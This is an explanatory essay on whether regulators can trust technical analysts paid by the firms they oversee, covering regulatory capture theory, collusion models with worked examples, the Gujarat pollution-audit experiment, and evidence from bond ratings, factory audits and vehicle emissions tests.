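# Whether regulators can rely on technical experts paid by the firms they regulate

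## What a regulator needs experts for and where it can get them

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over what the firms in some field may do. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines its usual tools as licensing, permitting, approval, inspection and enforcement. To use almost any of them, the regulator has to decide whether a technical claim is true, such as a firm's claim that its battery will not catch fire or that its drug does more good than harm.

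Sometimes the regulator's own staff can assess a firm's claim. Often they cannot do this alone, and the regulator relies on the judgement of an outside expert, who may be paid by that firm.

An in-house expert is a technical specialist whom the regulator employs and who answers to it. An outside analyst is a person or organisation that the regulator does not employ but whose technical findings it uses. A firm-paid analyst is an outside analyst whose fee comes from the firm under review, whoever chose the analyst. A public expert body is a publicly funded technical organisation that advises the regulator but is separate from it.

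### Why the firm knows more than the regulator

The firm knows more than the regulator because it designed the product, ran the tests and kept the records. Economists divide this advantage into two parts, a distinction the OECD study takes from work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. The first is hidden information, which means the firm already knows more about its own technology before the regulator sets any terms. The second is hidden effort, which means the regulator may later see the result but not how hard the firm worked for it. The study focuses mainly on utilities, where a network company can conceal the poor state of its assets and skimp on upkeep, while a rival that maintains its network properly looks expensive and loses business.

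The same two gaps appear when the claim is about safety. The firm knows which tests it ran and then abandoned, and whether its engineers tried hard to find faults or made only a token effort, but a clean test report may not show either.

Hiring more staff narrows an agency's gap in expertise but probably cannot close it. The political economist Christel Koop, in her contribution to *Regulatory agencies under challenge* (2016), by Eyre, Heims and colleagues, argues that an agency can never build up all the expertise it needs about products, production processes and costs, so some of it has to come from the companies. Drawing on work by David Coen, she adds that understaffed agencies rely more on the industry. The formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* assumes that only the firm knows what each policy would do, and that the agency can learn this only by monitoring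 the firm. Most regulators are less dependent on firms than that, but the assumption is reasonable for a field in which the firms do nearly all the research.

Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, opens with a 1950 remark by the US Supreme Court that an agency has the power to get information from the people best able to supply it and least inclined to. The working-paper version, *Securing Truth for Power*, points out that a firm cannot take back what it has disclosed, and that the regulator can use the information against the whole sector. Silence therefore protects every firm in the industry, but a single firm can end that protection by talking, which gives the regulator some leverage.

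Too much information can be as bad for a regulator as too little. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that US administrative law does nothing to regulate the flow of information into an agency, and that some of its doctrines inadvertently reward participants who overwhelm the agency with complex material. An agency with two people to read forty boxes of test data is not much better off than one that receives nothing. The gap in a regulator's knowledge therefore depends partly on what the firm withholds and partly on what the regulator can read.

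### What technical staff do about it

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a home battery and reports that it tested 300 cells without a fire. Technical staff can do four things with this claim.

Experts can decide before a battery test which temperatures to use, how many charging cycles to run, whether to test new or old cells, and what counts as a failure. If the firm decides these alone, it can choose, even in good faith, conditions that suit its product.

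Experts can interpret a firm's evidence, which takes more than checking that the numbers are there. Suppose a firm tests 300 battery cells and none catches fire. If one cell in every hundred were prone to catch fire, a batch of 300 would still pass about one time in twenty, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The test therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 100. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the firm would need to test some 30,000 cells without a fire or bring a different kind of evidence. Someone at the regulator has to know this, or the firm's true statement that no cells caught fire will mislead the regulator.

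They can repeat the calculations from the raw data. Suppose the firm left out two cells that burned, because its engineers blamed the test rig. Including them changes the record to two fires in 302, or about one in 150. Deciding whether the engineers were right about the rig takes judgement, and nobody outside the firm can make that judgement without knowing that the two cells existed.

They can also inspect the factory to see whether the cells coming off the line are the same as those tested.

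All of this demands knowledge of the particular industry, and the OECD study concedes that sector regulators seldom have the capacity or up-to-date information to overcome the firm's advantage. Pay is one reason. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, found that even regulators able to raise their own revenue struggle to recruit because the private sector pays more, particularly for digital and technological skills. Britain has around 90 regulators, and the report suggests that those short of the same skills pool their resources and set up centres of excellence. Otherwise, a regulator without the right staff has to find an outside analyst or take the firm's word.

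### Regulatory capture

The standard worry about relying on the industry is regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works primarily for the industry's benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has: to get subsidies, to keep out new rivals, to hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and to fix prices.

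One of Stigler's examples is a rule that looks purely technical. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and there was an engineering case for this because heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. The trucks with the lower limit were the ones that competed with the railways. Stigler also compared the states statistically and found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. The limits were therefore related to the interests of farmers and railways as well as to road quality.

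Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Readers have nonetheless identified the article with the idea since it was published. People then came to apply the phrase to almost any case in which a regulator failed or an industry did well.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think it is far too loose to infer a regulation's real purpose from who gains and who loses, as Stigler recommended. They object that an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, by mistake, through bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who saw a danger of tautology in this approach because all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

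Their own definition is narrower. Regulatory capture exists where the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. Anyone who alleges it should provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
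- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

This test is hard to pass. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the Board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but they question the evidence even there. They accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss some real cases of capture, and they prefer that error to the common one of seeing capture everywhere.

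The public interest is the part of the definition that is hard to pin down. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify it is to look at the statutes that the legislature passed and the courts upheld. This works reasonably well for a safety regulator, because the statute usually sets out what the regulator is supposed to protect. Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or wholly replace the regime. They expect weak capture to be fairly common.

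Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes some of the ways an expert's advice can go wrong. An analyst may read an ambiguous result in the firm's favour out of habit, or in the hope of another contract, without anyone at the firm having asked for it. That reading can still lead the regulator to approve a battery that burns. A regulator would therefore be mistaken to wait for proof of capture before checking an analyst's work. It is sensible to demand proof of intent from someone making an accusation, but a regulator deciding how to arrange its technical advice needs only a plausible way for the advice to go wrong.

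### Four questions about any arrangement

People often describe an analyst as "independent" or "third-party" and leave it there. Neither word conveys much. Four questions get further:

- Who chooses the analyst?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the questions, and who decides what the analyst may see?
- Who controls the report?

Whoever chooses the analyst can pass over those with a reputation for strictness, and whoever pays can take the next contract elsewhere. The power to set the questions matters because an analyst told to study only new battery cells will learn nothing about old ones. Access matters because the firm's own summary leaves out the two burnt cells in the example above. Whoever controls the report decides who sees drafts, who may cut passages, and whether a bad result reaches the regulator.

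The table compares five arrangements on these questions. It shows the usual form of each, which a statute or contract can change.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the analyst? | Who pays? | Who sets the questions and access? | Who controls the report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house experts | Regulator | Regulator, out of taxes or an industry levy | Regulator, as far as its legal powers reach | Regulator |
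| Public expert body | The body, which hires its own staff | Government | Regulator and the body between them; access depends on legal powers or the firm's consent | The body, or the regulator it advises |
| Analyst whom the regulator chooses and pays | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, as far as its legal powers reach | Regulator |
| Analyst whom the regulator chooses and the firm pays | Regulator | Firm | Regulator, though the firm often holds the contract and the data | Regulator, if the terms provide for it |
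| Analyst whom the firm chooses and pays | Firm | Firm | Firm, within any rules the regulator lays down | Firm, unless the law requires it to hand the report over |

Industry money appears in nearly every row of the payment column. Koop notes that most independent regulators, other than general ones such as competition and environmental authorities, are funded wholly or partly by fees from the companies they regulate. By that standard, industry pays many in-house experts too. But a levy that every firm in a sector owes by law differs from a fee that one firm pays to one analyst, because the firm cannot ordinarily stop paying the levy when it dislikes a finding. Levies may even help a regulator stay independent of government. Charles Randell, a former chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the power to levy gives the big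 financial regulators a measure of autonomy, whereas central government can in effect deprive the Gambling Commission or the Environment Agency of money. The OECD study likewise concludes that the source of a regulator's funds matters less than how its budget is set and spent.

The four answers can also conflict. An analyst paid by the regulator who sees only the documents the firm selected may learn less than an analyst paid by the firm who has full access to its laboratory. This makes it hard to judge how much weight a finding deserves just from who paid the analyst.

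The same questions apply to a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and scoring what it does. They also try to get past the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Before release, the model runs only on machines the developer controls, so an outside tester needs either the developer's permission or a law that compels access.

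## Finding where an expert's judgement can bend

When an analyst finds a fault in a firm's product, the firm would usually prefer that the regulator not find out. Whether the analyst speaks up depends partly on character, which a regulator can do little about, and partly on what the analyst would lose by speaking. Economists have studied those losses most closely in the case where the firm pays the analyst to keep quiet. Outright bribes are uncommon, but the hope of a contract or a job can have the same effect.

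### A regulator, an inspector and a firm

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce how hard supervisors look and how much they report to their superiors. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to regulation, with the US Congress relying on an agency for information about a monopoly. With a regulator in place of Congress and an inspector in place of the agency, the model runs as follows.

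The firm has either low costs or high costs, and only the firm knows which. Suppose it needs $8 million a year if its costs are low and $10 million if they are high. A regulator that cannot tell has to allow $10 million, or a high-cost firm would close, so a low-cost firm keeps $2 million that it does not need. (Laffont and Tirole also let the firm choose how hard to work at cutting costs, which complicates the sums but not the logic.)

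The inspector then investigates, and with some probability finds proof of the firm's true costs. Laffont and Tirole assume that this proof is hard evidence, meaning that the inspector can show it or hide it but cannot forge it. The inspector can therefore lie only by hiding proof and claiming to have found none.

Proof of high costs does the firm no harm, since the regulator was going to allow $10 million anyway. Proof of low costs would take $2 million from it, so the firm would spend up to that amount to keep the inspector quiet. Some of the money goes to waste on the way, because both sides risk prosecution and because an official who receives expensive dinners would rather have had the cash. Laffont and Tirole express the waste as a rate: for each dollar of benefit that reaches the inspector, the firm spends 1 + λ dollars. The inspector therefore reports honestly if

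s₁ − s₀ ≥ D / (1 + λ)

Here s₁ is what the regulator pays an inspector who brings proof, s₀ is what it pays one who reports finding nothing, and D is what the firm gains from silence. To keep the inspector honest, the regulator must pay at least as much extra for proof as the firm could deliver to the inspector in return for silence. With D at $2 million and λ at 0.25, the extra must be at least $1.6 million.

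Few regulators could pay bonuses of that size, but they can change the other side of the condition. Banning gifts and side payments raises λ, so less of the firm's money gets through. Regulators can also reduce D, and Laffont and Tirole find that a Congress worried about collusion would do this by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs. That leaves the firm less hidden profit to protect, but it also gives the firm less reason to economise, even if nobody ever takes a bribe. Laffont and Tirole suspect that these preventive rules, and their effect on how industries perform, matter more than observable attempts at influence.

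Under this model, if an inspector cannot forge evidence, a report that proves a problem is believable, but a clean report could come from an inspector who found nothing or from one who hid something. A regulator that can recheck only some reports should therefore start with the clean ones.

How far this applies to expert advice depends on the kind of evidence. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft. A laboratory log that records two burnt battery cells is therefore hard information, while the opinion that the test rig caused the fires is soft, and an analyst can slant that opinion without hiding anything. Much of what regulators want from experts is opinion like this, so the model probably understates the regulators' difficulty.

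Laffont and Tirole also assume that the inspector is diligent. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) let the firm pay the inspector in advance not to look. An inspector who never looked has no proof to hide, which presumably makes the deal harder to expose. They find that whoever is in charge can ignore this danger if inspection is cheap and likely to find something, which would not be true of a battery test that takes months and is often inconclusive.

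### A cheap auditor and a costly one

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study a company whose shareholders cannot tell whether the manager is being honest. The shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing extra but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who costs money but by assumption never colludes.

The inspector example shows why someone might want both. Suppose the regulator pays an external auditor $300,000 a time to recheck 30% of the inspector's clean reports, and an inspector caught hiding proof loses $4 million in penalties and future earnings. Hiding proof then costs the inspector $1.2 million on average. The firm keeps its $2 million only in the 70% of cases without a recheck, so the most it could deliver to the inspector is $1.12 million, which is less than the inspector's average loss. The regulator spends an average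 of $90,000 per clean report and does not have to promise a $1.6 million bonus. This works only if the external auditor always finds what the inspector hid and the inspector has $4 million to lose.

Kofman and Lawarree point out that punishing the firm more harshly raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. In the condition above, a fine that follows a bad report adds to D. Penalties still have a use, because in their model auditors are worth having only when they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

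Rewarding honesty also has a drawback. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers an employer who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. Tolerating some collusion can be cheaper, although the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent.

### What honesty costs a firm-paid analyst

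An analyst with a regular client can face the same choice without anyone offering a bribe. Suppose the analyst earns $200,000 a year from a client and expects this to continue for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth about $1.34 million today. If an unfavourable report brings a 50% chance of losing the client, writing one honestly costs the analyst about $671,000 on average.

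A false report carries a risk of its own. If exposure would cost the analyst $3 million in lawsuits and lost business, honesty pays when

q × L ≥ c × V

where q is the chance that someone detects a false report, L is the cost of exposure, c is the chance that a bad report loses the client, and V is the value of the client. With these numbers q has to be at least 0.671 / 3, or about 22%.

Whether an analyst faces a 22% chance of detection depends on the fault. A defect that starts a fire in one battery out of 10,000 could take years to be discovered, and somebody would then have to trace it back to the report. The delay also weakens the deterrent. If exposure comes five years later, the $3 million is worth about $2.04 million today, and the threshold rises to about 33%.

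The table shows how the threshold moves with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest bad report | Cost of exposure | Chance of detection at which honesty starts to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm chooses the analyst and pays | $671,000 | $3 million | 22% |
| Firm chooses, regulator pays the same fee | $671,000 | $3 million | 22% |
| Regulator chooses, firm pays | About zero | $3 million | About zero |
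| Regulator chooses, but the firm can offer other work worth $50,000 a year | $168,000 | $3 million | 6% |
| Official hoping for a job at the firm | $268,000 | $1 million | 27% |

Taking the choice of expert away from the firm changes a great deal, even if the firm still pays. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar reform. Having the regulator pay changes nothing by itself, because the firm can still give the next contract to someone else. The regulator has to control both present and future contracts and watch for side work. The fourth row assumes that a bad report brings a 50% chance of losing that side work. Even with the threshold at zero, the regulator needs some chance of detecting poor work, since careful testing takes time and an analyst whose position is safe may not bother.

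The last row applies the same calculation to an official at the regulator. Suppose a job at the firm would pay $200,000 a year more than the public post for ten years, which has a present value of $1.34 million, and a strict finding cuts the chance of an offer from 30% to 10%. The official's expected loss is then 20% of $1.34 million, or about $268,000. This is much less than the analyst would lose, but the official has less to fear from exposure, so the threshold is higher.

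Laffont and Tirole consider hopes of a later job in industry more pervasive than cash bribes. They quote a warning from J. Ronald Fox, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense, that an officer who controlled contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. The incentive would reverse, however, if firms preferred to hire officials who had been strict and capable.

All the inputs here are made up, and many people are honest even when it leaves them worse off. The exercise is useful mainly for seeing which number a proposed reform would change.

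### Routes that need no bribe

In the cases above, the analyst knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. A firm can also get a favourable report from an analyst who is sincere.

The simplest way for a firm to get a favourable opinion is to choose the expert. Suppose ten competent analysts study the battery tests with two burnt cells, and three of them honestly believe that the test rig was at fault. A regulator that picks an analyst at random gets this lenient opinion three times in ten. A firm that knows the analysts' past reports can get it every time without anyone changing their mind. If the firm doesn't know their views, it can quietly hire three of the ten and submit only the report it likes best, which will be lenient about 71% of the time. Public funding would not prevent any of this as long as the firm did the hiring. The regulator would have to choose the analyst itself, or at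 least see every report the firm commissioned.

Dependence on access can also bend an expert's judgement. An analyst who will need the firm's laboratory or data next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, even if the government pays the analyst's salary. In the calculation above, the loss of access replaces the lost fee. The firm also influences what the analyst knows. Legal powers to demand records help more here than changing who pays the analyst, but outside testers of unreleased AI models often have no such powers.

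Firms can also hand over too much information. Wagner calls this "information capture" when the excess gives them control over a regulator's decisions. US agencies must by law consider everything that participants submit on a proposed rule. Wagner describes a barrage of letters, calls, meetings, memoranda and petitions that continues even after the agency has published the rule. A participant can succeed by wearing the others down, without convincing anyone. Forty boxes of documents might hold 100,000 pages, which two people would need about a year to read at two minutes a page.

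Groups with less money drop out as the pile of documents grows, and the agency loses the people who might have told it which pages mattered. Wagner argues that this process affects even officials who are determined to resist it, and sometimes happens without any intent to manipulate. She is writing about rulemaking, starting from pollution and toxic chemicals, but an outside analyst with a fixed fee and a deadline is probably just as vulnerable.

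*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how regulators can come to see the world as the industry does, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He proposes that people more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, look up to or know socially. In 2010, staff setting up the new US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. When a company executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, thinking this person was one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

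Most of Kwak's evidence for these mechanisms comes from experiments in psychology and economics. In one, participants believed that a trivia quiz had sorted them into "stars" and others. The sorting was effectively random, but the stars received better offers when the participants bargained over money. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

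Bargaining games differ greatly from bank supervision, and these results do not prove that a shared outlook ever changed a regulator's decision. Kwak accepts that academic theories, think tanks and elected presidents also pushed US regulators towards looser rules before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. He told ProMarket in an interview that he thought cultural capture had become less common.

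His account still helps in deciding where to look. He expects the effect to be strongest where the industry has high status, where its people resemble the regulators, and where the questions are so technical that staff rely on their trust in whoever is making the argument. He also expects it to matter more as bribery gets harder, so a regulator that has stopped improper payments should not assume the advice it now receives is neutral.

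Such beliefs can also be hard to change. An official who admires a firm may not know where the opinion came from, whereas one who sides with it for money would switch for a better offer. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan said at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury Secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy.

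### Which routes a change of payer would close

The table takes the narrowest reform, in which the regulator pays the analyst and everything else stays as it was.

| Route | Effect if only the payer changes | Outward sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of losing the client | Little, while the firm still chooses | Firms replace analysts after bad reports; one client supplies much of an analyst's income |
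| Hope of a job at the firm | None | Officials join firms soon after deciding cases in their favour |
| Selection of agreeable analysts | None, while the firm still chooses | Lenient analysts gain clients; firms commission reports that they never submit |
| Dependence on access | None | Firms delay or narrow access after criticism; reports rest on the firm's own summaries |
| Flooding with material | None, unless the money also buys more reading time | Submissions are long, late and without a usable summary; other participants drop out |
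| Shared outlook and status | Little | Staff meet mostly with industry and adopt its arguments without checking them |

Some of these signs, such as who meets with regulators, are easy to count. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90% of the commission's 475 meetings over the previous five months. Kwak uses this estimate to show how few other groups had enough staff to attend regularly.

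But each sign can have an innocent explanation. Large banks had a lot at stake in the rules under discussion and probably knew things the Commission needed to hear. A firm may replace an analyst for being slow, and an analyst who passes nearly every product may simply have careful clients. Someone the firm did not choose has to retest the same products to find out.

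## Measuring how much payment by the firm changes the findings

A researcher who wants to measure how payment affects an analyst's findings needs a second reading of whatever the analyst examined, and other analysts who work on different terms. Economists arranged both in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which provides the strongest evidence on the subject. Researchers who studied bond ratings, factory audits and vehicle tests had to rely on existing records.

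### The Gujarat experiment

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court had introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily, because inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, for about a day each time, measured pollution in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

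The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement, so its review of them was mostly a formality. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

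The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, picked at random, under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
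- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings. Its first three rows combine regression estimates by Duflo and colleagues for eight air and water pollutants.

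| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap between the two (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

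Under the old system, the colleges found about 44% of readings over the limit, and auditors passed roughly two-thirds of those. Under the new system, auditors passed about one in seven of the readings over the limit.

The last two rows concern fine particles in boiler exhaust, and "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Readings could cluster there without any cheating by auditors, since plants might clean up only as much as the law demands, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. But then the back-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not. The colleges found 59% of the particulate readings over the limit, while auditors reported only 7% over it. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a narrow pass, even where the plant was much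 cleaner, which was cheaper than measuring and unlikely to attract attention.

The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, and did not merely attract more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, with the same people and equipment. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

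About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at the plants. Pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. A fall of 0.211 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

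Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because the board rarely imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even once its auditor told the truth.

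The emissions estimate is also less certain than the results on reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to 0.114 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations. They estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive. In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study.

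### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The whole package of changes produced the fall in false reports from 28.8 to 5.4 points. In terms of the break-even condition in the previous section, random assignment removed most of the fear of losing a client, back-checks raised the chance of detection, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the board excluded them. The second-year bonus then rewarded accuracy directly. Any one of these changes, or some combination of them, might account for most of the fall.

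To isolate the effect of payment, the researchers would have needed a group of plants that still chose their own auditors, with the central pool paying the same fee as before and no back-checks or bonus. Testing every combination of the four parts would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. They also expected some of the parts to fail alone. Central payment does little while plants still choose their auditors, as the previous section argued, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. This argument from incentives is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

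There is some weaker evidence about two parts of the new system, one of which is the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had drifted down during the first year. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that auditors became more truthful. But the researchers did not vary the bonus at random, so something else that changed for these plants at the same time could explain the jump.

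Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where plants still chose and paid their auditors. They call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that regulators may be able to improve a firm-paid analyst's reports by using back-checks, even if nothing else changes.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

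A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those changes, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. A general change in bond quality could not explain this, since it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

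In a sample of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

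The study by Jiang and colleagues isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, but not perfectly, because an issuer who pays can also take its business elsewhere. They describe their result as consistent with issuers gaining bargaining power.

The bigger difficulty is that a higher rating is not necessarily a less accurate one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for the issuers. Bonsall argues that a contract between agency and issuer encourages the issuer to share private information. If so, S&P's ratings before 1974 were too harsh because it lacked that information.

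Both studies can be right about the facts, because Jiang and colleagues measured how far the ratings rose, and Bonsall looked at whether those ratings predicted what happened next. The pattern in the fees favours the conflict of interest as the explanation for the rise, since better information ought to have changed ratings elsewhere too. But private information might matter most for risky borrowers, so the pattern is not decisive. The rise of 20% of a category therefore can't all be counted as bias, since some of it may have been a correction.

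*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. If who pays mattered more than everything else, S&P and Fitch should have differed from Egan-Jones in the same direction. But the agencies also differ in their staff, methods and access to companies, so the comparison cannot show what any one of them would do if someone else paid it.

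Investors can also benefit from generous ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without the extra capital. A regulator that pays an analyst should likewise consider what it would prefer to hear. For example, a regulator that has already announced its approval of a product may not welcome a report of a fault.

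A long relationship with the client also seems to affect the findings. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that firms with a longer history at a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Investors apparently noticed, since they demanded a discount on these firms' bonds. A regulator that knows how long an analyst has worked for a client could likewise give less weight to a favourable report.

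### Factory audits and vehicle tests

Companies that buy goods from distant factories often send auditors to see whether working conditions meet a code of conduct. Either the buyer or the factory may pay for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Audit teams also reported fewer when a member had audited the same factory before, when all the members were men, and when the team had less experience or training.

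This finding points in the same direction as the Gujarat result, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the payer at random and there is no second measurement to check an auditor's report on working conditions against. Factories that pay for their own audits might really have fewer violations, perhaps because they prepare for a visit they had to pay for. The result on training is still a useful warning. An inexperienced team can miss violations without any conflict of interest, so a regulator that took over the payment but hired beginners might lose as much as it gained.

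Emissions tests on cars are useful for a different reason. The motorist is always the customer, but some garages have more competitors than others, which makes it easier for a customer who fails to go somewhere else next time. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined how garages respond to this competition.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* draws on 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Districts with many garages may have different cars and drivers, so competition may not explain all of the difference in pass rates. Still, the loss of failed customers fits the explanation that garages pass cars to keep business. It also suggests that the power to choose the analyst can bias findings even when the source of payment stays the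 same.

Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where garages cannot compete freely on price, because a garage that cannot offer a cheaper test can still offer a more lenient one. This matters for a regulator considering fixed fees to stop analysts from cutting corners. Gujarat combined its fixed fee with random assignment of auditors. If firms had kept choosing their own auditors, the fixed fee might have covered the cost of proper sampling but still left auditors competing to be lenient.

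### Whether reputation keeps analysts honest

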